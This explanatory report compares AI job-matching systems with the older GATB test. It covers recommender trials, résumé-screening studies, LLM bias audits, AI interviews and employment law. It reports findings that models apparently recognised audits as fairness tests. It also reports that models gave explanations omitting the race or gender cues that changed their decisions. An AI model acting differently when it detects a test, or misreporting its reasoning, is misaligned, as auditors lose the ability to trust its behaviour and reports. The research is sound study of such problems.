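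New Haven could still be sued over the exam after the ruling. Michael Briscoe, a Black firefighter, had the highest oral score of all 77 lieutenant candidates but ranked 24th because the written exam counted for 60 percent of the total score. He sued the city for disparate impact, and in 2011 an appeals court let his case go ahead.

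## What AI matching systems predict, and how well

The Employment Service could defend the GATB with hundreds of studies that compared test scores with supervisors' ratings of people's work. Most AI matching systems learn from data that is easier to record, such as clicks, applications and past hires, and researchers have seldom compared these systems' scores with how well people do the job.

### From profiles to a ranked list

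A job site with millions of users can't examine every pair of person and vacancy closely. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, describe the usual sequence. The software first retrieves a pool of plausible candidates or vacancies, then removes those that fail a fixed requirement, such as location or work authorization, and finally ranks the rest with slower, more accurate models. If the first step misses a well-qualified person, the later steps never consider them.

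Many systems score how well a job seeker and a vacancy match by turning each into a list of numbers. The recommender on Sweden's largest job board, which the public employment service runs, does this using only a record of clicks. Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot built it with the service and describe it in *How can AI improve search and matching?* (2023). It starts from a table with a row for each job seeker, a column for each vacancy, and the number of clicks in each cell. An algorithm gives every job seeker and every vacancy a list of 128 numbers. It scores a pair by multiplying the numbers in matching positions on the two lists and adding up the results. It adjusts the lists until the scores are close to 1 where the person clicked and close to 0 where they didn't. Empty cells count for less because the person may have disliked the job or never seen it.

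If each list had two numbers instead of 128, a job seeker with the list (0.9, 0.1) would score 0.74 with a vacancy at (0.8, 0.2) and 0.18 with one at (0.1, 0.9). Nobody chooses what the numbers stand for. People who click on the same ads end up with similar lists, so each person sees ads that similar people viewed. The system can't recommend anything to someone who has clicked on fewer than three vacancies in the past month.

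The French public employment service has detailed records on job seekers and vacancies, as well as clicks. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) describes a model, developed with the service, that uses two neural networks. One turns a job seeker's skills, experience, location and other details into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a vacancy. The model uses these lists to score vacancies for each job seeker. It was trained on people who had found work, with the aim of making the job each person took outscore other vacancies by a set margin. If the margin is 1, the job they took scores 3.2 and another vacancy scores 2.7, the lead is 0.5, which is 0.5 short of the margin. Training adjusts the networks to minimize the total of these shortfalls.

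The French service's existing method is closer to the published formulas of the VG-GATB system. The method compares the job seeker's stated wishes and qualifications with the vacancy on a list of criteria and takes a weighted average of the results. In the version that Bied and colleagues tested, occupation and skills each had a weight of about 33 percent, location 10 percent and pay about 7 percent.

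### Clicks, applications and hires as criteria

A model's training target is the outcome it learns to predict, and it corresponds to the criterion in the GATB studies. The table compares the GATB with some of the recommenders that Bied and colleagues surveyed.

| System | What it ranks | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| GATB formulas | People for jobs | Mostly supervisors' ratings |
| Swedish public employment service | Vacancies | Clicks |
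| CareerBuilder | Vacancies | Applications |
| LinkedIn | Vacancies | Applications and saved jobs |
| Indeed | Vacancies | Clicks and applications |
| Danish and Dutch public employment services | Occupations | Hires |
| French public employment service, neural network model | Vacancies | Hires |

A click shows that a job title looked interesting. An application also reflects whether the person thinks the job is worth the trouble of applying, and a hire adds the employer's decision. But all three happen before the person has done any work in the job. Supervisors' ratings were unreliable and probably somewhat biased, but they were judgments of work. Retention is a better measure of job performance than hiring, because an employer keeps only people it finds good enough, but it is still imperfect because good workers also leave for better jobs.

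Systems that rank candidates for employers have similar targets. Zhao and Wei review one that learned from clicks, users' later actions, and résumé relevance. In an online test lasting nine working days, it raised the click-through conversion rate by 17 percent. This is good evidence that people used the new ranking more, but not that the candidates did their jobs well. A study of a recommender for recruiters at the job site Jobindex, which covered 17 months and 41,390 jobs, also measured how recruiters used the suggestions.

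Vendors also sell models that score how well a candidate fits a job. Eightfold AI's *Evaluating the promise and pitfalls of LLMs in hiring decisions* describes the company's own match score as trained on real hiring data. *Decision Traces* (2026) criticizes commercial platforms, including Eightfold's, for typically analyzing résumés or interviews without connecting them to people's later performance.

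A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, learns mainly by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. It has no hiring target unless someone adds one. A recruiter can ask it to grade a résumé from 1 to 100, but nobody has fitted that grade to clicks, hires or ratings. Some companies use language models alongside a ranking system instead of as one. The job site Indeed, for example, uses them to write messages explaining to job seekers why it is recommending a job, and the number of these messages grew from 1 million to 20 million a day.

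Some public agencies use another kind of model to estimate how likely a new job seeker is to stay unemployed for a long time, so that staff can offer help early. The agency eventually learns how long nearly everyone registered with it stayed unemployed, whether or not the model flagged them. But the estimate doesn't show which job a person would do well. The results also become harder to interpret once the agency acts on the estimate, because successful help makes the prediction look wrong.

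### Outcomes missing for people who were turned away

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied résumé screening at a Fortune 500 company using 88,666 applications from 2016 to 2019 for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95 percent of applicants on the résumé alone, and one in ten interviews led to a hire. Out of 1,000 applicants, about 50 got an interview and 5 got a job. The company's records show how the 50 did in their interviews but not how the other 950 would have done.

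This is the range restriction problem from the GATB studies in a more severe form. If an employer admitted only the top 5 percent of scorers, a validity of 0.3 would shrink to about 0.12 among the people it admitted. With the GATB, missing outcomes mainly distorted estimates of how well an existing test worked, but a matching model also learns its formula from the incomplete records. If a company has never interviewed anyone without a master's degree, it has no data on whether such people would succeed, and it won't get any if the model keeps rejecting them.

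Li and colleagues trained a model to estimate each applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed. They used several methods to compare its choices with the recruiters' choices, even though the recruiters had rejected many of the people the model preferred.

They began with the applicants who had been interviewed. To learn what recruiters favored, they trained a separate model to predict whom recruiters would interview. Given one applicant who got an interview and one who didn't, it ranked the interviewed applicant higher 77 percent of the time. But among the people interviewed, those with higher scores from this model were no more likely to be hired. When the recruiter model and the hiring model ranked a candidate differently, the company hired 5 to 8 percent of those the recruiter model ranked higher and 17 to 20 percent of those the hiring model ranked higher. A system can therefore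 imitate past screening decisions quite well without helping to find people who get through the next stage.

Range restriction could explain some of this, since the recruiters had already removed the applicants they liked least. So the researchers also estimated how applicants who weren't interviewed would have done, based on the results of similar applicants who were. If recruiters interviewed one in ten applicants with a certain background, each one interviewed counted as ten. By this estimate, the company would have hired 32 percent of the applicants the model chose, compared with the 10 percent it actually hired from the recruiters' choices.

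The estimate is sound only if the recruiters weren't relying on something important that the data lacked. This is plausible because they never met the applicants. The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, which allowed a check because some recruiters were much stricter than others. The few applicants a strict recruiter let through did no better in interviews than those a lenient one let through, though they should have if recruiters were good at spotting talent.

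The study also tested a second model, which gave extra credit to applicants whose chances were hardest to estimate, so that the company could fill gaps in its data by interviewing them. The estimated hiring rate was 27 percent, slightly lower than the first model's, and the racial mix of applicants was very different.

### Why a hire is not good performance

The comparison with recruiters is impressive, but it counts candidates as successes if they satisfy the company's own interviewers and accept the offer. If the interviewers prefer people who resemble them, a model that predicts their decisions will learn that preference. Li and colleagues mention a reported audit of another résumé screener, which found that it most favored the name Jared and having played lacrosse in high school.

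The researchers had job performance ratings for only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in their training data. Among workers with performance data, those the main model scored higher tended to have better ratings and more promotions, though this could have been due to chance. A version trained on job offers predicted top ratings by more than chance would explain. The workers recruiters seemed to prefer performed worse, if anything. The researchers caution that this small group may be unrepresentative. These results give reason to doubt that the recruiters were accepting a lower hiring rate to get better workers, but they don't establish the model's validity for job performance.

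An employer could check an AI system the way researchers checked the GATB with Virginia's sewing machine operators. The employer would store the system's scores for new workers unseen for a year, then compare them with the workers' performance. This check would cover only people who had passed the employer's usual screening. To learn about people it normally turns away, the employer would have to interview or hire some of them.

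### What the Swedish recommender changed

A recommender can be useful to job seekers even if nobody knows whether it predicts performance, and a randomized trial can measure this usefulness directly. Le Barbanchon and colleagues ran one on the Swedish job board from April 2021 to March 2022, covering 1.9 million users and 605,000 vacancies. Some users saw a personal list of recommendations and others saw the ordinary website. The researchers also randomized which vacancies could appear on the lists, and they left some local markets out of the trial to check whether recommendations took jobs from other people.

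Users who got recommendations clicked 44 percent more often on the vacancies recommended to them, but their total clicks rose by only 0.4 percent because they looked at fewer other vacancies. Within six months, their employment rate was about 0.65 percent higher in relative terms. If 500 of every 1,000 people in the comparison group had work, about 503 of every 1,000 people with recommendations would. Recommending a vacancy raised a person's chance of working at that workplace by 10 percent. *How can traditional AI improve search and matching?*, another version of the paper, reports increases of 0.6 percent in employment and 5 percent in the chance of working at the recommended workplace.

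People applied more often to recommended jobs, but the additional applications succeeded less often than the ones they would have sent anyway. Had they succeeded as often, they would have raised employment in the recommended jobs by 3.1 percent. The lower success rate reduced this to about 2 percent, and crowding of applicants made little further difference.

The trial meets a standard that most GATB pilots missed, because it compares the system with what people were doing before and measures the result with employment records. The gain is small, but showing a list to one more person costs little. The researchers found no significant increase in hiring by the firms whose vacancies they promoted, and they did not measure how well anyone worked. They compared the list with no list, so the result doesn't show whether ranking by clicks is better than ranking by something else.

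### Choosing the target in France

Bied and colleagues first compared the rankings produced by the weighted list of criteria and the model trained on hires, which differed greatly. On average, the vacancy that the hiring model ranked first for a job seeker was 2,027th by the criteria, and the vacancy that the criteria ranked first was 4,403rd in the hiring model. The typical application to a vacancy recommended by the criteria had an estimated 2 percent chance of success, compared with 6 percent for one recommended by the hiring model.

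*Designing labor market recommender systems*, an earlier paper on the French project, reported that in 57 percent of cases the algorithm placed the job a person later took among their first 100 recommendations. That is a demanding test with so many vacancies to choose from. But people take a job they happen to find and get, and a better one may have been further down the list or absent from their search.

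In March 2022, 18,947 job seekers in one French region each viewed ten vacancies chosen by one of five methods. When the criteria alone determined the choice, people clicked on 4.2 percent of the vacancies and applied to 0.45 percent. A method that kept the half of the vacancies with the highest hiring scores and then ranked them by the criteria raised the click rate by 0.64 percentage points. Only three people in the experiment got a recommended job.

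The second experiment, in June 2023, tested six methods on 30,973 participants. One model predicted applications instead of hires. Another predicted hires, using people's stated preferences and predictions of where they would apply as additional inputs. Both led to about twice as many applications as the criteria did. Hires were still too rare for a firm comparison. The criteria led to 0.42 hires per 1,000 recommended vacancies, or about 20 hires if the six groups were the same size. A mixture of the improved hiring model and the criteria had about three times that rate, but the evidence for a difference was weak.

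Bied and colleagues argue that none of these targets is quite what a job seeker should want. In their model of job search, a person gains from seeing a vacancy only if they apply, get the job and prefer it to continuing to search. Under their assumptions, the value of a vacancy is proportional to

p × −log(1 − a)

where a is the chance that the person applies and p is the chance that an application succeeds. Suppose vacancy A has a 0.5 percent chance of attracting an application and a 6 percent chance that the application succeeds, while vacancy B has chances of 2 percent and 2 percent. A model that predicts applications rates B four times as highly as A. A model that predicts the success of an application rates A three times as highly as B. By the formula, B is worth about a third more than A.

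When application rates are this low, −log(1 − a) is almost the same as a, so the formula gives nearly the same ranking as the overall chance of applying and being hired. This helps explain why the improved hiring model came close to the theoretical best. But that comparison depends on the researchers' own model of what job seekers value. The researchers did not observe whether people were happier or better paid in the jobs they found.

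The formula also ignores employers' gains, which is the opposite of what the VG-GATB planners chose. A system can therefore score very well on the French measure even when no one knows how well it predicts job performance.

### Language models that read résumés

It is hard to test whether a language model picks the right person from a set of résumés when nobody knows who that is. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, addressed this by building pairs of résumés in which one was better by design. They took 186 real job descriptions in 25 categories and used language models to write résumés that met exactly the required qualifications. They then removed some of those qualifications from one copy, or added some of the employer's preferred qualifications to another.

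They gave the pairs to nine models. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better-qualified candidate in 96 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from random choice. Larger and newer models generally did better, and the best models now available are newer than those tested. Accuracy varied by job and was lower when the two résumés were more alike. When the candidates were equally qualified, the models often chose one anyway, even though they could decline to choose.

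The 96 percent is how often a model notices a qualification that the researchers added or deleted, so it can't be compared with the GATB's validity, which concerns how well people do their jobs. Castleman and colleagues call their measure "criterion validity," but their criterion is the employer's own list of requirements. A model with a perfect score would have applied Duke Power's diploma rule without error, whether or not a diploma mattered for the work. The researchers acknowledge that a high score is necessary but not sufficient for validity in practice.

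A model also needs to give the same person about the same score each time. *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) collected 4,600 ratings of interview answers from nine models and found that repeated ratings of the same answer were unreliable. The models were supposed to use a five-point scale, but their ratings also carried only about as much information as a two-point scale with both grades used equally often.

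Varshney and Ganuthula (2025), in *Signal or Noise?*, gave three models the same task with no company named, with a multinational or a startup as the employer, and with less context. Average scores differed significantly in four of their eight analyses. Some differences may be sensible, since a startup and a multinational could want different people, but an employer would still need to know which differences reflect the job and which are noise. Zhao and Wei also describe an audit that tested two commercial personality-inference systems on 94 people and found that results were unstable when details such as the file format changed.

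### Interviews conducted by AI

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports the largest experiment on AI in hiring, in which an AI interviewed applicants but people did the scoring. A recruitment company received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. It randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and could ask its own follow-up questions. Afterward, applicants took a standardized test of language and analytical skills, and a human recruiter reviewed everything and decided whether to make an offer.

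Recruiters made offers to 8.70 percent of applicants assigned to human interviewers and 9.73 percent of those assigned to the AI. Applicants assigned to the AI were also 18 percent more likely to start a job and 17 percent more likely to still be employed after a month. About 60 percent of the company's recruiters had expected the AI's interviews to be worse, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where Jabarian works.

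Starts and one-month stays rose by almost the same proportion, so people who started after an AI interview were about as likely to last the month as those who started after a human one. The company hired more people without losing them sooner, which suggests that recruiters had been turning down applicants who would have stayed. One possible reason, based on the transcripts, is that the AI covered more of the required topics and its interviews had more of the features that went with offers in human interviews.

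Recruiters scored their own interviews in one group and the AI's interviews in the other, and a recruiter may judge a conversation differently after taking part in it. When the AI had done the interview, recruiters also relied less on the interview score and more on the language test. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the whole change in procedure, including how it changed recruiters' judgments.

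Jabarian and Henkel's 2026 revision of *Voice AI in Firms* adds that the workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive. Productivity is closer to the GATB's criterion than anything in the recommender trials. But Zhao and Wei point out that only some of the hires had performance records, and that the three productivity measures covered different sets of workers. The revision also compares the average output of two groups, while estimating validity would require knowing whether people with higher interview scores did better work. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory position at the recruitment company.

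*Better Together* (2025) reports two field experiments in which an AI interviewed candidates and wrote a report on each one for the recruiter. Candidates chosen with the AI's help passed a final human interview about 20 percentage points more often than those chosen without it. In the first experiment, only 1,108 of the 4,323 people invited completed the AI interview, so the results are for people willing to do it. The final interview result is also an interviewer's judgment, made before the candidate starts work.

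### From one job, employer or year to another

Validity generalization depended on more than 700 studies of nearly the same test, and nobody has a comparable collection for AI matching. Zhao and Wei did not average the results of the 40 works they reviewed, because the tasks, applicants and outcomes differed too much for a common measure.

A matching model may also change between studies. The French researchers retrained their hiring model on newer data before the second experiment, so the two experiments used the same model design but different formulas. In 2022, the model led to about 16 percent more applications than the criteria did, though the evidence was weak. In 2023, the retrained model had no advantage. Chance could explain the difference between the two results.

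Language models can change even more abruptly, because a vendor may replace one version with another. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared the "fast" and "slow" versions of several providers' models. The two versions of ChatGPT gave average ratings of 91.8 and 92.0 for a finance job, but 65.8 and 43.3 for a fraud-related job. A company that checked only the finance ratings would have concluded that switching versions was safe.

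The best experiments also cover narrow groups. Li and colleagues studied professional jobs at one company. The AI interview experiment covered 43 client companies in different industries, but all the jobs were in entry-level customer service and one recruitment company did the hiring. The Swedish trial covered a whole national job board, but the effects on who got recommended jobs were about twice as large for people who were young, unemployed or less educated. A service with a different mix of users should expect a different average effect.

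AI companies have one advantage over the Employment Service, which is that they have more data. With 75 workers, the average in the older GATB studies, a correlation of 0.25 has a standard error of about 0.11. With 30,000 workers, the standard error would be about 0.005, so a large platform could tell whether validity really differs between jobs without relying on results from other studies. But it would need records of how people performed after they were hired, which employers hold and seldom share. Zhao and Wei describe an audit of a public employment pipeline that had about 497,000 records of candidates and vacancies but no data on what happened later with the employer.

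## Group differences in what AI matching systems do

The committee could check whether the GATB was fair because it had test scores and supervisors' ratings for thousands of Black and white workers. Researchers who study AI systems rarely have such ratings, so most use methods that need no performance data. The most common method is to give a model copies of a résumé that differ only in details such as the name, and see whether its answers differ. This tests for unequal treatment of otherwise identical applicants. Other researchers compare the shares of each group that a system selects, which tests for adverse impact. Neither method can test predictive or performance fairness, because those kinds of fairness depend on how well people do the job.

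### The same résumé with a different name

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used both methods on 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They first had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, rate each applicant from 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants got a 5 more often than white applicants, but got a 4 or higher less often. Which groups faced adverse impact therefore depended on the cutoff, though the sample was too small to measure any of these gaps precisely. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the gaps came from the model or from real differences in qualifications.

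Researchers made eight versions of each application, with names and pronouns suggesting a man or a woman who was Asian, Black, Hispanic or white. Eight models generally rated the female versions moderately higher than the male ones, and the minority versions moderately higher than the white ones. A later version of the paper, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), suggests that the preference came from training meant to correct bias.

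In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of profiles for entry-level jobs, asking whether each candidate should get a phone interview. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, recommended interviews for candidates with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than for those with Black-sounding names, and for men 1.92 points more often than for women. None of the 13 later models significantly favored white names, and nine favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favored women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant racial or gender gap.

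One model is too little evidence about 2023 to conclude that newer training reversed an older bias. Gaebler and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 rated minority teachers higher, so the task may matter as much as the model's age. Averages for a whole race can also hide differences between men and women. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious résumés in which leading models favored women but disadvantaged Black men.

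### How the question changes the answer

Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, had 22 models choose between two résumés for jobs in 70 occupations, then swapped the male and female names and repeated the choice. The models chose the woman 56.9 percent of the time, and all 22 favored women. When they rated the same résumés one at a time, the gap shrank to a negligible 0.09 standard deviations. The order of the résumés mattered more than the names, and the models chose the first candidate 63.5 percent of the time. An employer could cancel out the order effect by running each comparison in both orders.

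A study of salary estimates found the opposite. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and had five models estimate a salary. All five gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1 to 3 percent. One of the five, GPT-4o-mini, was among the models that preferred women in Rozado's study.

However, the versions also described men with words like "decisive" and women with words like "empathetic," as real references often do. When the researchers used the same wording for both in 300 résumés, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Much of the original gap therefore came from the wording.

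*Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025) tested six smaller open models on 332,044 Indian job ads, asking them to choose between an equally qualified "Mr. X" and "Ms. X." The share of women chosen ranged from 1.4 percent for one model to 87.3 percent for another. Even after the researchers adjusted each model's threshold so that it chose women for half the jobs, most of the models chose women for lower-paid jobs, with a pay gap of about 9 percent in one model and 57 percent in another, though one model chose them for better-paid jobs. Because the candidates differed only by title, the models could rely only on stereotypes, so these gaps are probably larger than they would be with full résumés. But the pattern resembles what GAO found at the Employment Service in 1980, when women received nearly their share of referrals but mostly to lower-paying jobs.

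### More realistic prompts

Many audits use short prompts that mention no particular employer. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with such prompts, told the models not to discriminate, and found almost no bias. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture. When the prompts included details about Meta, three leading models recommended interviews for Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for white candidates with the same résumé. Across all their tests, the gaps reached 12 points and always favored Black candidates over white candidates and women over men.

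Small changes to the instructions had unpredictable effects. The racial gap disappeared when the researchers told the three models to explain their reasoning before deciding, but it returned when they also told the models to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. An employer couldn't have found the bias by reading the explanations, because they never mentioned race or gender, even for the 63 résumés on which one model changed its decision when the researchers changed the candidate's apparent group.

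Karvonen and Marks had more success editing the models directly. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers compared the average lists for texts about Black and white people, and for texts about men and women, to find the direction in which each pair differed. They then moved every new list to the midpoint between the two averages along each direction. This cut the gaps to below 2.5 points. It also worked when the only sign of race on a résumé was a historically Black college, but it requires access to the model's internals, which most employers don't have.

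The most recent models look better. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five of them, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups found a significant gap after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, Black candidates scored about 0.05 points higher than white candidates on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant after the correction. The advantage of being listed first was about as large as, or larger than, any racial difference the study measured.

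The study also exposed a weakness in simple audits. When the researchers gave the models four identical résumés with names suggesting different races, the models always ranked them equally. But when the researchers asked afterward what the request was for, the models' answers usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. The researchers therefore also mixed names with résumés of varying quality, and the answers then almost never included that explanation.

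These results are reassuring about current models, but the study used only 12 résumés for hiring and minimal prompts. Karvonen and Marks found that bias can stay hidden under those conditions. An employer should test the model with the prompts, job descriptions and company details it actually uses, and retest when any of them changes.

### Gaps that a name swap cannot find

Changing the names on applications can't reveal much about a system that doesn't use names. Sweden's recommender learns only from clicks, so if women and men click on different ads, it will give them different recommendations even though it has no data on their sex. Systems that use sex as an input can produce gaps more directly. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi cite a 2024 study of Chinese job boards in which recommenders that used gender produced systematic gaps between women and men.

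Removing names from résumés doesn't solve the problem either. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the teaching applications, each group's selection rate hardly changed. A simple statistical model could still predict applicants' race and gender quite accurately from what was left.

Comparing selection rates can reveal such gaps if the comparison is detailed enough. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports the audit mentioned earlier, which covered 497,000 records from Barcelona's public employment service from 2017 to 2022. Staff there search for candidates with commercial software and then draw up shortlists by hand. Women made up 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired, which suggests little adverse impact overall. But for full-time jobs, the service shortlisted 9.0 percent of women and 11.9 percent of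 men, a ratio of 0.76. For part-time jobs, the rates were almost equal. The service also matched women to lower-paying vacancies than men in 15 of 20 sectors.

The audit can't show what caused these gaps. The software allowed staff to filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did, and the vendor didn't disclose how it ranked people. The records also lacked candidates' skills and experience, so the women and men may not have been equally suited to the jobs. The gap in shortlisting shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an audit's result would have depended heavily on the year it covered.

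### Austria's employment forecasts

A system can also disadvantage a group by accurately predicting how an unequal labor market will treat that group. Austria's public employment service (AMS) developed a model to help decide how much support each job seeker should get. The model used details such as age, gender and education to sort people into groups with high, medium and low chances of finding work, according to *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023). The AMS planned to give the most support to the medium group.

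*Austria's employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem* (Kayser-Bril, 2019) reported that the model gave lower scores to women and to people with disabilities. Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, said the system took reality into account but "logically it cannot discriminate itself," a remark that the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *AMS algorithm* criticizes. The lower scores would have been accurate, and fair to women in the predictive sense, if women and men with the same score found work equally often. But the criterion was employment, which depends partly on how employers treat women and on who looks after children, so even an accurate forecast carries those disadvantages into the agency's decisions.

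A lower score would have increased a woman's support if it moved her from the high group to the medium one, and reduced it if it moved her from medium to low. Digital Watch's *Discriminatory employment algorithm towards women and disabled* reports Kopf's reply that women would receive half of the agency's resources and were underrepresented in the lowest group. Outsiders could not easily check how the scores worked, because the AMS had published only two of its 96 statistical models.

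*Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (2023) uses a toy model to show how a similar rule could increase inequality. In the model, an agency first gives program places to 40 percent of job seekers at random, and 56 percent of women and 44 percent of everyone else become long-term unemployed. When the agency then limits the programs to people in the middle range of predicted risk, the gap grows from 12 to 17 percentage points. The model does not estimate what would have happened in Austria.

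A deeper problem is that a person's chance of finding work doesn't show how much help would raise that chance. Suppose a course would raise one woman's chance from 20 to 35 percent and one man's from 50 to 55 percent. A rule that favors medium chances would give the man the place, although the course would raise the woman's chance by three times as many percentage points.

The AMS piloted the system in 2018 but never put it into regular use. Austria's data protection authority banned it in August 2020, a few months before its planned national launch. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the Federal Administrative Court sided with the AMS that December, but a higher court ordered it to reconsider the case. On September 1, 2025, the lower court ruled for the AMS again. It found that advisers were responsible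 for the assessments and could correct the scores after interviewing the job seeker, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*.

The tool no longer existed, although Eurofound says the decision supports its continued use. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that in the fall of 2020 the AMS had to delete the data and everything it had developed, losing work worth about €2.5 million. Kopf said the agency would not revive the tool. The case was about data protection, so the victory did not establish that giving women lower scores was lawful under discrimination law.

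### Whether the committee's argument carries over

The committee's argument that an imperfect test screens out a larger share of the good workers in a lower-scoring group applies to any score that meets the same assumptions, not only to GATB scores. The formula for the gap in average scores between equally good workers in the two groups, (1 − r²)m, also applies to any such score.

Suppose a system selects the top 20 percent of majority applicants. The table shows its chance of selecting someone who would perform one standard deviation better than the average majority applicant.

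| Gap in average scores (standard deviations) | Majority, validity 0.3 | Minority, validity 0.3 | Majority, validity 0.6 | Minority, validity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 29% | 22% | 38% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 15% | 38% | 24% |
| 0.9 | 29% | 8% | 38% | 15% |

Better prediction helps good workers in both groups, but it doesn't remove the difference between the groups. A smaller gap in scores reduces that difference more. The gap on the GATB was close to the one in the bottom row, while the gap on the retailer's personality test described earlier was close to the one in the top row.

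Nobody can place most AI systems in this table, because their validity is unknown and audits that swap names don't measure the score gap between real groups of applicants. Those audits use identical résumés, which removes any difference in schooling or experience that would produce a gap. A model could score identical résumés equally and still select good workers from one group far less often. The gap could also favor women or minority applicants, or be close to zero, in which case the committee's argument would give no reason to adjust the scores.

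The argument is also weaker for systems that recommend vacancies. Jobseekers can still search for and find a suitable job that the system left out, but applicants rejected by a résumé screener usually can't get an interview another way. If a system's criterion is hiring, equal error rates mean only that people whom employers would hire have equal chances. If employers discriminate, passing over good workers whom they would have turned away doesn't count as an error.

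### The data that would settle it

None of these audits compared a system's scores with how well people of different groups later did their jobs, so both of the GATB-era definitions of fairness remain untested. To test them, a developer or public agency would need to keep:

- every applicant's score, the version of the model that produced it, and the stage at which the applicant dropped out
- applicants' own reports of their race and sex, stored apart from the data the model uses
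- the job's requirements, so that the comparison covers people competing for the same work
- a measure of performance some months after hiring, with records of output where possible, because supervisors' ratings may be biased
- the same measure for some people whom the system would normally have passed over.

The last item is the hardest to get. An agency could get it by referring to each employer a few people chosen at random from those who meet the job's requirements. If the system's validity is low, employers would lose little from this.

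The study would also have to be large. It would need about 250 workers from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a performance gap of a quarter of a standard deviation between people with the same score. It would need about 3,000 from each to have the same chance of detecting a difference in validity as large as the one in the GATB studies. Few employers hire that many people for similar jobs, but a large job site could combine records from many employers if they agreed to share them.

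A public agency could start by checking its own employment records to see whether people from different groups with the same score were equally likely to find and keep a job. For a system like Austria's, it would also need to offer some help at random and compare the results by group, because a forecast of who will find work can't show who would benefit from support.

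## What the law lets a matching system adjust

If a matching system scores one group lower, a developer could rank people within their own groups, as the Employment Service did. Congress banned that practice for the GATB in section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991, but it had in mind tests that people sit down and take. When Kim surveyed ways of reducing bias in predictive models in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), no court had ruled on them, and much of the law here therefore relies on analogy.

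### Whether a match score is a test

Section 106, as printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* (2011), applies only to "employment related tests," a term that Title VII does not define. Bent (2020) argues in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* that the term does not cover machine-learning models. In the same 1991 act, Congress used the broader term "employment practice" for disparate impact claims. The Americans with Disabilities Act, passed a year earlier, covers employment tests "or other selection criteria." Congress evidently knew how to write a law that covered more than tests, and its debates on race-norming were about the GATB and similar exams.

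Bent compares a model to an employer's use of school grades. Suppose an employer with a lawful affirmative action plan interviews white applicants with a grade average of at least 3.0 and minority applicants with at least 2.75. The cutoffs differ by race, but a grade average is not an employment test. In Bent's view, a model that predicts success from facts like grades is not an employment test either.

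The history can also support the opposite reading. The first Senate bill against race-norming covered "ability tests," but the final wording is not limited to ability. A résumé score that decides who gets an interview plays the same role in hiring as a GATB percentile did. Kim suggests a middle position, in which a model might fall outside section 106 if it relies on historical data, such as a résumé, instead of responses to assigned tasks. By that standard, an AI-scored interview is probably a test and Sweden's click-based recommender is probably not. A system that mixes assessment scores with résumé data would be harder to classify.

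A developer gains little if section 106 does not apply to its system. The next paragraph of the code makes it unlawful for race or sex to be even "a motivating factor" in an employment practice. Bent accepts that a model designed with race in mind would need a defense under Title VII, and proposes defending it as affirmative action under the Supreme Court's rulings of 1979 and 1987. An affirmative action plan has to respond to an imbalance in the workforce, avoid unnecessary harm to other workers, and be temporary. Section 106 has no exception for these plans, so whether a score counts as a test matters mainly to employers with such a plan.

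Fewer employers can now rely on that defense with confidence. In 2023 the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious university admissions, which makes the older employment cases look less secure even though the ruling did not concern employment. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, had already warned that courts would probably treat many fairness techniques as "algorithmic affirmative action." The risk is especially high for public agencies because the Constitution also binds them.

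### Different rules for different groups

Settled law bars separate percentiles, bonus points and separate cutoffs for different groups on a test. Bent cites a 2001 appeals court ruling, in a case about Chicago firefighters, that the city could not equalize the groups' average scores or add ten points to every Black candidate's score. In 2006 another appeals court held that Shreveport, Louisiana, had used different cutoffs when it separated civil service exam scores by race and sex. Courts have made an exception for physical tests. In 2016 one allowed a requirement of 30 push-ups for men and 14 for women because it considered the two standards equally demanding.

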